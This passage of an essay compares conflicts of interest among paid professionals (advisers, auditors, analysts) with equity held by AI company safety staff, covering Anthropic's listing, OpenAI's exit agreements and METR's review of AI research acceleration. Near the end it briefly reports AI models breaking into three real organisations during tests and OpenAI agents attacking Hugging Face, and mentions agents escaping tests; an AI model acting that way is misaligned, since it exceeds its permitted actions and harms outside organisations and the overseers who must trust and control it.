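Britain banned commissions on new investment advice at the end of 2012, as part of a reform called the Retail Distribution Review. Advisers now have to agree a charge with the client instead of taking a payment from the company whose product they recommend. The Netherlands introduced a similar ban at about the same time.

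Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review* assessed the reform for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. Professional Adviser's *Advisers charging post-RDR despite lower product prices* reported that product prices fell by at least as much as the old commissions, but advisers charged more. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) likewise concluded that advice had probably become more expensive for at least some clients. It also found that companies paying little or no commission could now compete on more equal terms.

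Lower product prices don't show that advisers' judgment improved. Removing the commission would make products cheaper even if advisers recommended the same ones. Advisers who sincerely believed in expensive funds, as many in Canada did, may have kept recommending them. The British reform also raised the qualifications that advisers needed, so even a clear improvement in advice could not be credited to the ban alone.

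Critics of the ban have worried most about small savers. Suppose, using invented figures, that advising any client costs £500 in time and that the old commission was 3%. A client with £10,000 brought in £300, less than the cost, while a client with £150,000 brought in £4,500, so large clients were in effect paying for small ones. If the adviser now charges everyone for the time spent, the small client's bill rises to £500, or 5% of their savings, and many small clients will decide to go without advice.

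*Financial advice for retail clients*, an article by the law firm Howard Kennedy, argues that this "advice gap" did appear. It quotes the FCA's findings that some consumers, once they could see the price of advice, decided it wasn't worth paying, that the average advised customer had over £150,000 under advice, and that many people were holding cash instead of investing. But small savers were never very profitable to advise, and people hold cash for many reasons. Europe Economics found little evidence that the charges had made significant numbers of people unwilling to pay.

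According to the FCA, about 8% of British adults had received financial advice by the time of its 2020 evaluation, up from 6% a few years earlier. Both figures date from after the ban took effect, so they don't show whether the ban initially reduced the number of people getting advice.

In 2020, Britain's FCA banned a narrower kind of payment, called contingent charging, for advice on pension transfers. Some employees have a defined benefit pension, which guarantees an income for life, and can exchange it for a pot of money that they invest themselves. Under contingent charging, the adviser earned a fee only if the client made the exchange. The FCA's *Evaluation Paper 25/1* explains that this gave advisers a reason to recommend unsuitable transfers, and that conflicts of interest over pay caused much of the poor advice in this market.

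An adviser with nothing to gain from a transfer can more easily judge it on its merits. But a client who should keep the pension now has to pay to be told so, and someone with little spare money may skip the advice.

### A duty to put clients first

American regulators have mostly tried to keep commissions but change what advisers owe their clients. A fiduciary duty requires the adviser to act in the client's interest, so a client can sue over a recommendation that mainly served the adviser. Variable annuities are insurance contracts that invest the buyer's savings and can later pay an income. Brokers who sell them have long been a concern because the more expensive ones tend to pay higher commissions.

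In 2016 the US Labor Department issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. Egan, Ge and Tang reported in 2022 that sales of expensive variable annuities fell by about half after the department proposed the rule. Sales became more responsive to what customers paid, and insurers offered more low-cost products. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, before it had fully taken effect, so much of the measured change came from firms preparing for it.

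State law provides another comparison, because courts already treat brokers as fiduciaries in some states but not others. In one large provider's sales records, brokers with a fiduciary duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities, whose returns depend on a market index but can't fall below a guaranteed minimum. The variable annuities they did sell had lower fees, higher returns and a wider choice of investments.

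The researchers used the pattern of sales to test whether the duty changed brokers' advice or only raised their costs and drove some out of business. They found that it also changed the advice. This is better evidence of improved advice than the fall in British product prices, because it shows brokers choosing different products. But the threat of a lawsuit mainly affects brokers who know they are favouring themselves. It could reduce unconscious bias only if firms respond by restricting which products their brokers may sell.

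### Replacing the audit partner

An audit firm puts one partner in charge of each client. Many countries limit how long that partner can stay in that role, and in the United States the limit is five years. After that, the firm keeps the client and passes the work to a colleague.

Supporters of rotation argue that a new partner will question things the old one had stopped noticing. The new partner also has no earlier approvals to defend, which should interrupt the year-by-year growth in bias that moral seduction theory describes. Opponents reply that the new partner knows much less about the client and may miss problems the old one would have caught.

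Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, tested these arguments using Chinese data on how often auditors had made companies correct their draft accounts before publication. In most countries, the public can't see these corrections because only the final accounts are published.

ACCA's *Quality audit* (2018) found that auditors made corrections in 75% of cases in a new partner's first year and 77% in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. Nearly twice as many corrections lowered profits as raised them, and the downward corrections cut reported profits by 16.2% on average.

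New partners made more corrections, which suggests that lost knowledge was not the main effect. The increase in the departing partner's final year is more surprising, because the same person had been less strict the year before. Lennox and colleagues describe rotation as a kind of peer review. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon open the files has a reason to correct them, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did when they faced back-checks. The departing partner must have been able to find more errors earlier, which suggests that the leniency was at least partly avoidable.

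American results are much less favourable. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them.

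They did find that audits took more hours and earned lower fees after a change of partner, though both effects reversed over the following years. Firms also used "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the audit before taking over. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, which could reduce the cost of rotation, but it also makes the successor familiar with the old partner's decisions, which could reduce the benefit.

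A second American study, by Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited and discussed in CPA Practice Advisor, found no improvement in audits under new partners and some sign of decline. In Taiwan, where a five-year limit began in 2004, Chi and colleagues found no consistent evidence that rotation improved audits.

Zhang explains the Chinese result by the importance in China of *guanxi*, or personal relationships, which may let a long partnership between auditor and client turn into collusion. If that is right, rotation helps most where auditors and clients are unusually close. The Chinese study also had a better measure of what auditors did, so weaker data may have hidden a benefit elsewhere.

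Chinese clients can also get around the rule, because a partner may return after a cooling-off period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that a return was more likely when the client had faced larger corrections just before the cooling-off period ended. The returning partners then treated their old clients more favourably than other partners did, judging by how often they modified the audit opinion. Some clients who disliked the stricter partner seem to have got the old one back.

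A more basic limit of rotation is that the new partner belongs to the same firm, and the same client still pays the fee. The agents who valued E-Settle favoured their own side within minutes of getting the job. Rotation can't remove a bias that appears that quickly, although it might stop small concessions from growing year after year.

### Replacing the audit firm

Making companies change audit firms is a stronger remedy, since the new auditor has no colleague's reputation to protect. Few countries tried this before 2016, when the European Union made it compulsory for listed companies, normally after ten years. Opponents feared it would raise costs and make audits worse. They included the American accountants' institute, whose members stood to lose long-standing clients.

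Italy has the longest record, having required listed companies to change audit firm every nine years since the 1970s. Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that new audit firms in Italy worked more hours for a lower fee in their first year, then charged more later. The quality of the audited profits was lower in the first three years than in later ones. This supports the argument about lost knowledge, at least for the early years of an audit firm's work with a client.

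But comparing early and late years under a nine-year limit can't show what would have happened without the limit. Knowing that another firm will eventually see the files may make every auditor more careful throughout, as it seemed to do with departing partners in China. The Italian result is therefore a better measure of some of rotation's drawbacks than of its benefit.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

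Investment banks employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. The same banks earn large fees by helping companies sell shares and arrange mergers, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst has just advised investors to sell its shares.

In 2003 and 2004, after the analyst scandals of the late 1990s boom, twelve firms agreed to a settlement with regulators, worth $875 million according to *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (Roland, 2025). The settlement created a firewall that restricted communication between analysts and bankers. The firms also had to pay for independent research and make standard disclosures (Freshfields, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025).

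A 2009 study by Kadan and colleagues compared analysts' recommendations before and after these reforms. Optimistic recommendations became less common. Analysts whose bank had business ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, although they were still reluctant to issue a negative opinion. Share prices had fallen sharply in the meantime, but that should have made analysts with and without such ties equally pessimistic.

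Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall after the reforms. Many banks had switched from five grades to three, so an investor could no longer tell a mild recommendation from a strong one. The switch also makes the before-and-after comparison less certain, because a "buy" did not mean quite the same thing in both periods.

A firewall stops bankers from demanding better ratings, but some reluctance to criticise clients remains. An analyst who never speaks to the bankers still knows which companies bring in fees and may still want the employer to do well.

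In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end what remained of the settlement, subject to court approval, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The banks had asked for this partly because FINRA Rule 2241, an industry rule adopted in 2015, also covers conflicts between analysts and bankers. They considered the old restrictions no longer necessary, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), and Roland quotes an SEC commissioner who called them "outdated and costly". The SEC's decision is not evidence that the firewall had failed, since it could equally mean that the later rule does the same job more cheaply.

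### Separating audit from consulting, and inspecting the files

Britain has tried a similar separation inside accounting firms. In 2020 its audit regulator asked the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from their consulting businesses by mid-2024. Each audit practice would have its own governance and accounts, and audit partners' pay would depend on the audit business rather than consulting profits.

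Most studies of consulting fees found no extra leniency towards failing companies, so there may be little of that bias to remove. Separation may help in other ways, for example by making audit quality matter more for promotion, but the company under audit still pays the auditor.

Public inspection adds a check by people whom the client doesn't pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB, whose inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audit files. They visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years.

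Lamoreaux tested the effect of these inspections in 2016 by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, since some countries did not let American inspectors examine auditors there. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often than those it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may have stricter auditors anyway, so this evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide.

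Inspectors mostly review the auditor's records, while the colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. A biased auditor who records only the evidence that supports the client may produce a file that looks complete. Inspection should therefore be better at catching skipped work than at catching a sincere judgment biased toward the client.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Main evidence | Size of effect | Costs and side effects |
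|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital limits on gifts and sales visits | Physicians before and after, with a matched comparison group | Promoted drugs' share down 1.67 points from 19.3% | Possibly slower news of useful drugs and safety warnings |
| State gift bans | Two states compared with states without rules | Odds of prescribing new drugs 39% to 83% lower, probably overstated | Slower uptake of useful drugs as well as useless ones |
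| Ban on advisers' commissions | British market before and after | Product prices down by at least the old commission; effect on judgment unclear | Dearer advice, and small savers may go without |
| Fiduciary duty for brokers | Sales after a proposed rule, and differences between states | Sales of expensive variable annuities down by about half | Legal and compliance costs |
| New audit partner | Corrections to draft accounts in China; regulator's data in the United States | China: corrections in 75% to 77% of cases, against 66%. United States: little or no gain | More hours, and partners in China can return |
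| New audit firm | Early and later years of audits in Italy | Lower quality in the first three years; long-run benefit unknown | More hours, lost knowledge of the client, higher later fees |
| Firewall between analysts and bankers | Analysts with and without business ties, before and after | Extra optimism about clients disappeared; reluctance to criticise them remained | Less informative recommendations |
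| Public audit inspections | Foreign auditors within and beyond inspectors' reach | More going-concern opinions and reported weaknesses | Cost of inspectors; may reward tidy files |
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | Randomised experiment in Gujarat | False reports of compliance down by about 80% | About $1,300 per factory |
| Disclosure | Laboratory experiments and payment records | Better advice when advisers could refuse the payment, often worse when they could not | Pressure on clients to comply |

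## AI company staff: what they stand to lose and how their safety judgments compare with outsiders'

AI companies rely on their own employees to judge whether a new model is dangerous, and many of those employees own shares in the company. Testers measure what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network, and "red teams" attack it to see whether its safeguards fail. Other staff write the system card, a public document about the model's abilities and safety test results. Executives then decide whether to release the model, delay it or limit who can use it.

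All of this work leaves room for judgment. If a model fails a dangerous task nine times and succeeds once, a tester has to decide whether to keep testing, and whoever writes the system card has to decide whether one success means that the model has the ability.

Some of the people responsible for safety at AI companies own very large stakes in them. Sam McCandlish, one of the seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leads much of the company's safety work. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026.

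### What Anthropic's employees own

NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. That average is misleading. The total may include the founders, and without them the average would be at most about $17 million. Anthropic also had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most of the staff joined after the company had granted its earliest and cheapest shares.

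IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports further details from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. Staff held options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.89. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so an average option was worth about $80 at listing. On 30 June, before there was a market price, the options were worth an estimated $98.2 billion in total. About $50.1 billion of this had vested, meaning the holders had already earned it. The other $48.1 billion still depended on conditions, which usually include staying at the company.

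An employee who resigns over safety may therefore give up a lot of money. But the prospectus totals don't show how much of a safety tester's pay is equity, or whether testers hold more equity than salespeople.

Before Anthropic's listing, employees could sell shares mainly when the company arranged a sale. In April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former staff, sold $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each. Now the share price changes every trading day. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but nine days later Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

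Employees can't react quickly to such swings. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes results. After that, most have to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, in many cases by at least 60 days, so a tester who finds a serious flaw in a model can't sell before the news gets out.

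Owning shares could make staff more careful, because a disaster would destroy the shares' value. It could also make them less willing to delay a release, because a delay has an immediate cost while the disaster may never happen. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the stakes could influence how staff approach safety, since the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits. This is a reasonable prediction, but he had not measured the effect.

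Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The founders' pledge is voluntary. Giving shares away reduces what the owner gains, but a founder who cares about the charity still has a reason to want a higher share price.

Employees may also have a say in who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors to protect the company's public mission. Tallarita thinks founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over safety, and the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

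OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is still private. It filed preliminary listing papers in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed its plans to list. OpenAI staff have sold shares through arranged sales, including one of about $6.6 billion that Reuters reported in October 2025. Google and Meta have long been listed and pay many employees partly in shares. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so delaying one AI model would probably affect an employee's wealth less there than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

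### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also use equity to discourage former employees from criticising them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

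Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation.

The agreements gave people a financial reason to hide their opinions, so the silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is weak evidence of whether they considered the company safe. The agreements may not have changed what those people actually thought.

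### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Outsiders rarely see enough of an AI company's data to check its staff's safety judgments. An exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

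They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could become dangerous faster than people can test them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind.

Anthropic had already published its own estimates of the speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at less than double. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI, and thezvi's commentary on METR's findings gives that card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 card put the figure at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la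 IA* (2026).

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team did not fully agree.

| Estimate | What it describes | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Effect of AI on research | Below 2 |
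| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Speed-up of research | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.7 |
| METR, benchmark analysis | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgment | Progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic staff polls | Employees' own productivity | About 12 |

The benchmark figures come from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards (invented numbers), the acceleration would be 1.9.

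Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

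### Whether Anthropic and METR disagreed

METR's "about twice" covers progress from every cause, including more staff and better ideas. The September system card concerned only the speed-up due to AI. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If *a* is the overall pace compared with before, and *s* is the share of the increase that comes from AI, the speed-up due to AI is roughly

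1 + *s*(*a* − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

METR's central figures therefore imply that AI increased the pace by a factor of slightly less than two, as Anthropic said. If the true pace were three times the old one, the same calculation would give a factor of 2.6, so METR's range also allows for Anthropic being wrong. METR also says that its interviews and the staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

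METR also had newer data, including unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that these models explain why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card. thezvi notes that with only the released models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump in 2026 and then carried on at its old pace. If research is accelerating, a later measurement should be higher than an earlier one even when both are accurate.

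The August risk report is harder to defend. Anthropic showed METR a private version and, according to Brinsa, its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version left out that doubt. METR calculated that one of the private report's main indicators implied 1.97, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News.

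That criticism is fair, but it is poor evidence of unconscious bias. If owning shares had distorted what Anthropic's staff believed, the private version should have been as reassuring as the public one. The difference looks more like a decision about what to publish. Anthropic may have wanted to protect trade secrets or to appear further from its threshold, and the two versions alone can't show which.

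The two sides mostly agreed on the risk itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

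### Why the gap is not evidence of bias

Anthropic and METR could both be right, because they answered different questions with data from different dates. In the motorcycle case, by contrast, both sides guessed the size of the same award from the same file, so if their guesses differed, at least one was wrong.

It isn't clear whether a shareholder should want a high or low estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's work. A low estimate keeps the company below a threshold in its own policy, but a high one may impress investors. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about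 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers know which way to look for bias in auditors, because an auditor's client nearly always wants clean accounts, but they don't know which way to look for it in these estimates.

Outsiders had also expected less acceleration than Anthropic reported. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some outsiders underestimated the acceleration by more than Anthropic's staff did, probably because they lacked information, and some of the staff may have lacked it too. METR isn't a perfectly neutral benchmark. It takes no payment from AI companies, but people who choose to work there are likely to be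 worried about AI already. The same kind of selection complicates the studies of physicians and advisers.

Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking METR's work, because METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second concerns safety, but the people who decided what to remove also own shares in the company. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that a company report in the following weeks would cover, among other things, where Anthropic stands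 against its safety policy.

### Staff who spoke against their own interest

Calls for slower development from within AI companies suggest that equity does not reliably make staff complacent. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a public letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down.

These calls show that a large stake doesn't stop people from worrying about AI or saying so. They are weaker evidence that the stake has no effect. People who sign a letter keep their shares, and a slowdown that binds every company would not put any of them behind its rivals. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Amodei was less conditional on the day of the listing, when he said the company would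 take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe.

Employees who resign can lose equity that has not yet vested. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. He spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company went public.

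Coxon evidently believed what he said, and money did not keep him quiet. But we can't infer from one resignation how the thousands who stayed would judge the same evidence. Resignations can also make the remaining staff more uniform. If the most worried people leave, those who write the next system card will be less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Hiring may have had a similar effect. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew. People who joined in 2026 were choosing a company that was already rich, so if their judgments differ from those of early staff, the reason might be who applied rather than what they were paid.

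Companies have also published damaging information about themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In August OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies were under some pressure to disclose. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and a company that hides a break-in risks much worse trouble if the victim finds out. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, including catastrophic risks to humanity, but these are weaker evidence of candour because American law requires companies to warn investors about risks and the warnings help protect them from lawsuits.

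### The missing measurement

No published study has measured financial bias in AI company staff. Nobody has randomly given some safety testers equity and others cash, paid testers for accurate private judgments, or compared the judgments of employees who own a lot of stock with those of employees who own little.

Anthropic's listing would let researchers make a rough comparison of the same testers' judgments before and after they were free to sell their shares. The testers would assess anonymised test results both times. Researchers would need a comparison group of staff at another company, because the models, the threats and public opinion are changing at the same time. They would also need permission from Anthropic, which controls its staff's time and the test results.

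## Where the comparison between paid professionals and AI company staff holds and fails

No study has directly measured financial bias among AI company staff, so the best available evidence comes from other professions. How far that evidence applies depends on whether AI companies share the conditions that caused the bias in those professions.

### What probably carries over

Paid professionals and AI company safety staff both work with vague standards, and this similarity has the broadest evidence behind it, including the experiments on auditors and forensic experts. Safety staff have to decide whether a risk is "low" or a safeguard "adequate", and neither word has an agreed measure.

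AI company staff get slow feedback on their estimates of disaster risk, and a release without a disaster is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose one tester thinks each new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and another thinks 5%. Ten releases without a disaster would be 90% likely if the first tester is right and 60% likely if the second is, so neither would have much reason to reconsider. The Canadian fund advisers kept their beliefs despite years of poor returns, which were much easier to see. Staff get quicker feedback on smaller failures, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test.

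An employee also knows about their shares long before seeing a test result. In the urn experiments, learning about the financial stake before seeing the evidence made advice more self-serving. A company can't hide employees' pay from them, but it could ask them to grade test results without telling them whose model produced the results.

Loyalty to colleagues probably matters at least as much. The agents who valued E-Settle took sides within minutes of getting the job. An AI company's employees may spend years among people whose work and savings depend on the same releases.

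### Hiring people who believe in the company

Selection could make a company's staff less worried than outsiders without changing anyone's mind. In a public online discussion, an OpenAI employee wrote that many people who fear human extinction from AI refuse to join the company. Some who join and care a great deal about the danger leave because they become stressed or feel sidelined. The employee knew of only one colleague whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such fears, in circumstances the employee called complicated. The employee also wrote that most people there treat the work as an ordinary job and have no strong views about where it leads. This is one person's impression of a fast-growing company, but it shows how a workforce could become less worried without anyone planning it.

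Anthropic attracts many people who are worried about AI, but to join, they usually also have to think the company does more good than harm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined to help design the character of its Claude models, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, but still thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. Someone with the same fears and a lower opinion of Anthropic would be less likely to apply. This selection may leave its staff cautious about AI in general but too trusting of their own company's safeguards.

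Staff at several AI companies seem to believe that their employer would use powerful AI more responsibly than whoever would replace it, but they can't all work for the most responsible company.

Paying the current staff differently wouldn't correct this kind of bias. Some of the Canadian fund advisers, for example, invested in much the same way before they earned commissions.

### Differences that could strengthen or weaken the bias

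An auditor owes investors an impartial opinion, while an AI safety tester works openly for the company. The tester also has only one employer to please, whereas an audit firm can lose a client and keep the rest. Both differences should make the tester more biased, but this claim rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. The first difference also matters only if a duty of impartiality reduces bias, and there is little evidence that it does. The E-Settle agents still favoured their own side when told to be impartial.

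An AI company employee's equity can be worth millions of dollars, far more than a $20 lunch or a 15-cent commission. On DeAngelo's reasoning, a bigger stake should increase deliberate shading. The evidence doesn't clearly show that unconscious bias also grows with the stake. Small payments affected prescribing almost as much as payments in general did, and a small test of the urn experiment with far higher stakes found no significant difference. Having a stake may matter more than its size, but no experiment has tested stakes close to the value of this equity. A fortune in shares is also harder to overlook than a free lunch, so some employees may guard against its influence.

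If an AI system causes a catastrophe, the people who approved it will suffer along with everyone else. This should discourage them from deliberately shading their judgments, since few people would approve a model they expected to kill them. It offers much less protection against honest mistakes. The Canadian advisers put their own savings into the kind of funds they sold, and securitisation managers bought houses before the crash. These were real choices by working professionals, but the stakes were money rather than lives.

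Many safety staff joined because they feared the technology, which should make them quicker to see danger, but the evidence for this is anecdotal and comes mainly from employees who have warned the public or resigned. Their earlier beliefs may not protect them for long, because the debaters' opinions moved towards whichever side the organisers gave them. Fear can also provide an excuse. Medical residents became more willing to accept gifts after researchers reminded them of their sacrifices, and an employee who took the job to prevent a disaster has an even better reason to think that their company must stay ahead.

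Releases are group decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether it is safe enough to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement in the company's prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

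Sharing a decision made people more selfish in the dictator game. A tester at an AI company might similarly assume that someone more senior will catch a mistake. But a group can also include people with nothing to gain. A trust appoints most of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed it to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The committee's chair sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company but not on the commercial board, though many of the nonprofit's other directors sit on both. The argument that these bodies reduce bias is based on their design rather than on evidence of their effects.

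Some AI companies write down in advance which test results would require stronger safeguards. This should weaken unconscious bias, because staff have less freedom to decide afterwards that a bad result doesn't matter. The forensic experts were less biased on the more factual of their two scales, which indirectly supports this. But a threshold is only useful if staff can tell when a model has crossed it. Reasonable versions of METR's benchmark analysis gave results too far apart to establish whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. A precise limit also doesn't prevent lying, since the Gujarat auditors had one and many reported readings just below it.

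### Which way the bias would run

Unlike an audit client, an AI company can gain from an alarming result. A model that can find weaknesses in any computer network is dangerous but also an impressive product.

Safety staff judge both how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work. The company gains most if customers and investors think the model is extremely powerful and well controlled, so a financial stake might lead staff to overrate both. However, staff would have a reason to underrate the model's abilities when it is near a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards. The incentive to think well of the safeguards is more consistent, so researchers looking for bias should probably start with staff's judgments of them. Nobody has yet tested this argument.

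### Cash or equity for risk evaluators

Adam Scholl argues in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that roughly everyone whose job at an AI company is to sound the alarm could lose huge sums by doing so. He thinks companies could avoid this conflict simply by paying these people in cash.

Cost is not a serious obstacle to paying evaluators in cash instead of equity. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal estimated that mid-level researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost about $570,000 a year for each evaluator, or $57 million a year for a hundred. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. A tester's role may be only to supply evidence to executives who hold far more shares, and paying the tester in cash does not remove the executives' conflict of interest.

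The main objection is that equity makes a warning more credible. An evaluator who loses money by warning against a release has shown that they mean it. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who stands to lose along with them. Equity adds less credibility outside the company, because many people already dismiss warnings of extinction as advertising.

The objection doesn't account for what happens when nobody warns. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and evaluators with equity warn less often.

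| | Paid partly in equity | Paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 10 dangerous models | 4 | 8 |
| Warnings about the 90 safe models | 2 | 12 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 67% | 40% |
| Dangerous models with no warning | 6 | 2 |

In this example, a warning from an evaluator with equity is more credible, but three times as many dangerous models get through without a warning as when evaluators are paid in cash. Cash is better if the company takes the extra warnings seriously, and equity may be better if it would ignore them. The participant who raised the objection saw the company's response as a key question and still favoured cash. Another replied that a company already has a broken process if its response depends on how much a warning cost the evaluator. The criticism is fair, but such a company still has to decide how to pay its evaluators.

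Carlsmith grants that the conflict is real. He separates its effect on what employees believe from the plainer problem that the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. He still planned to accept equity when he joined Anthropic. He wanted to give some of it away, but he also wanted to be financially secure and able to fund his own projects and help his family. He noted that a cash salary can also discourage people from making trouble. He added that if companies paid safety staff less than other researchers, strong candidates might choose to work on making models more powerful instead.

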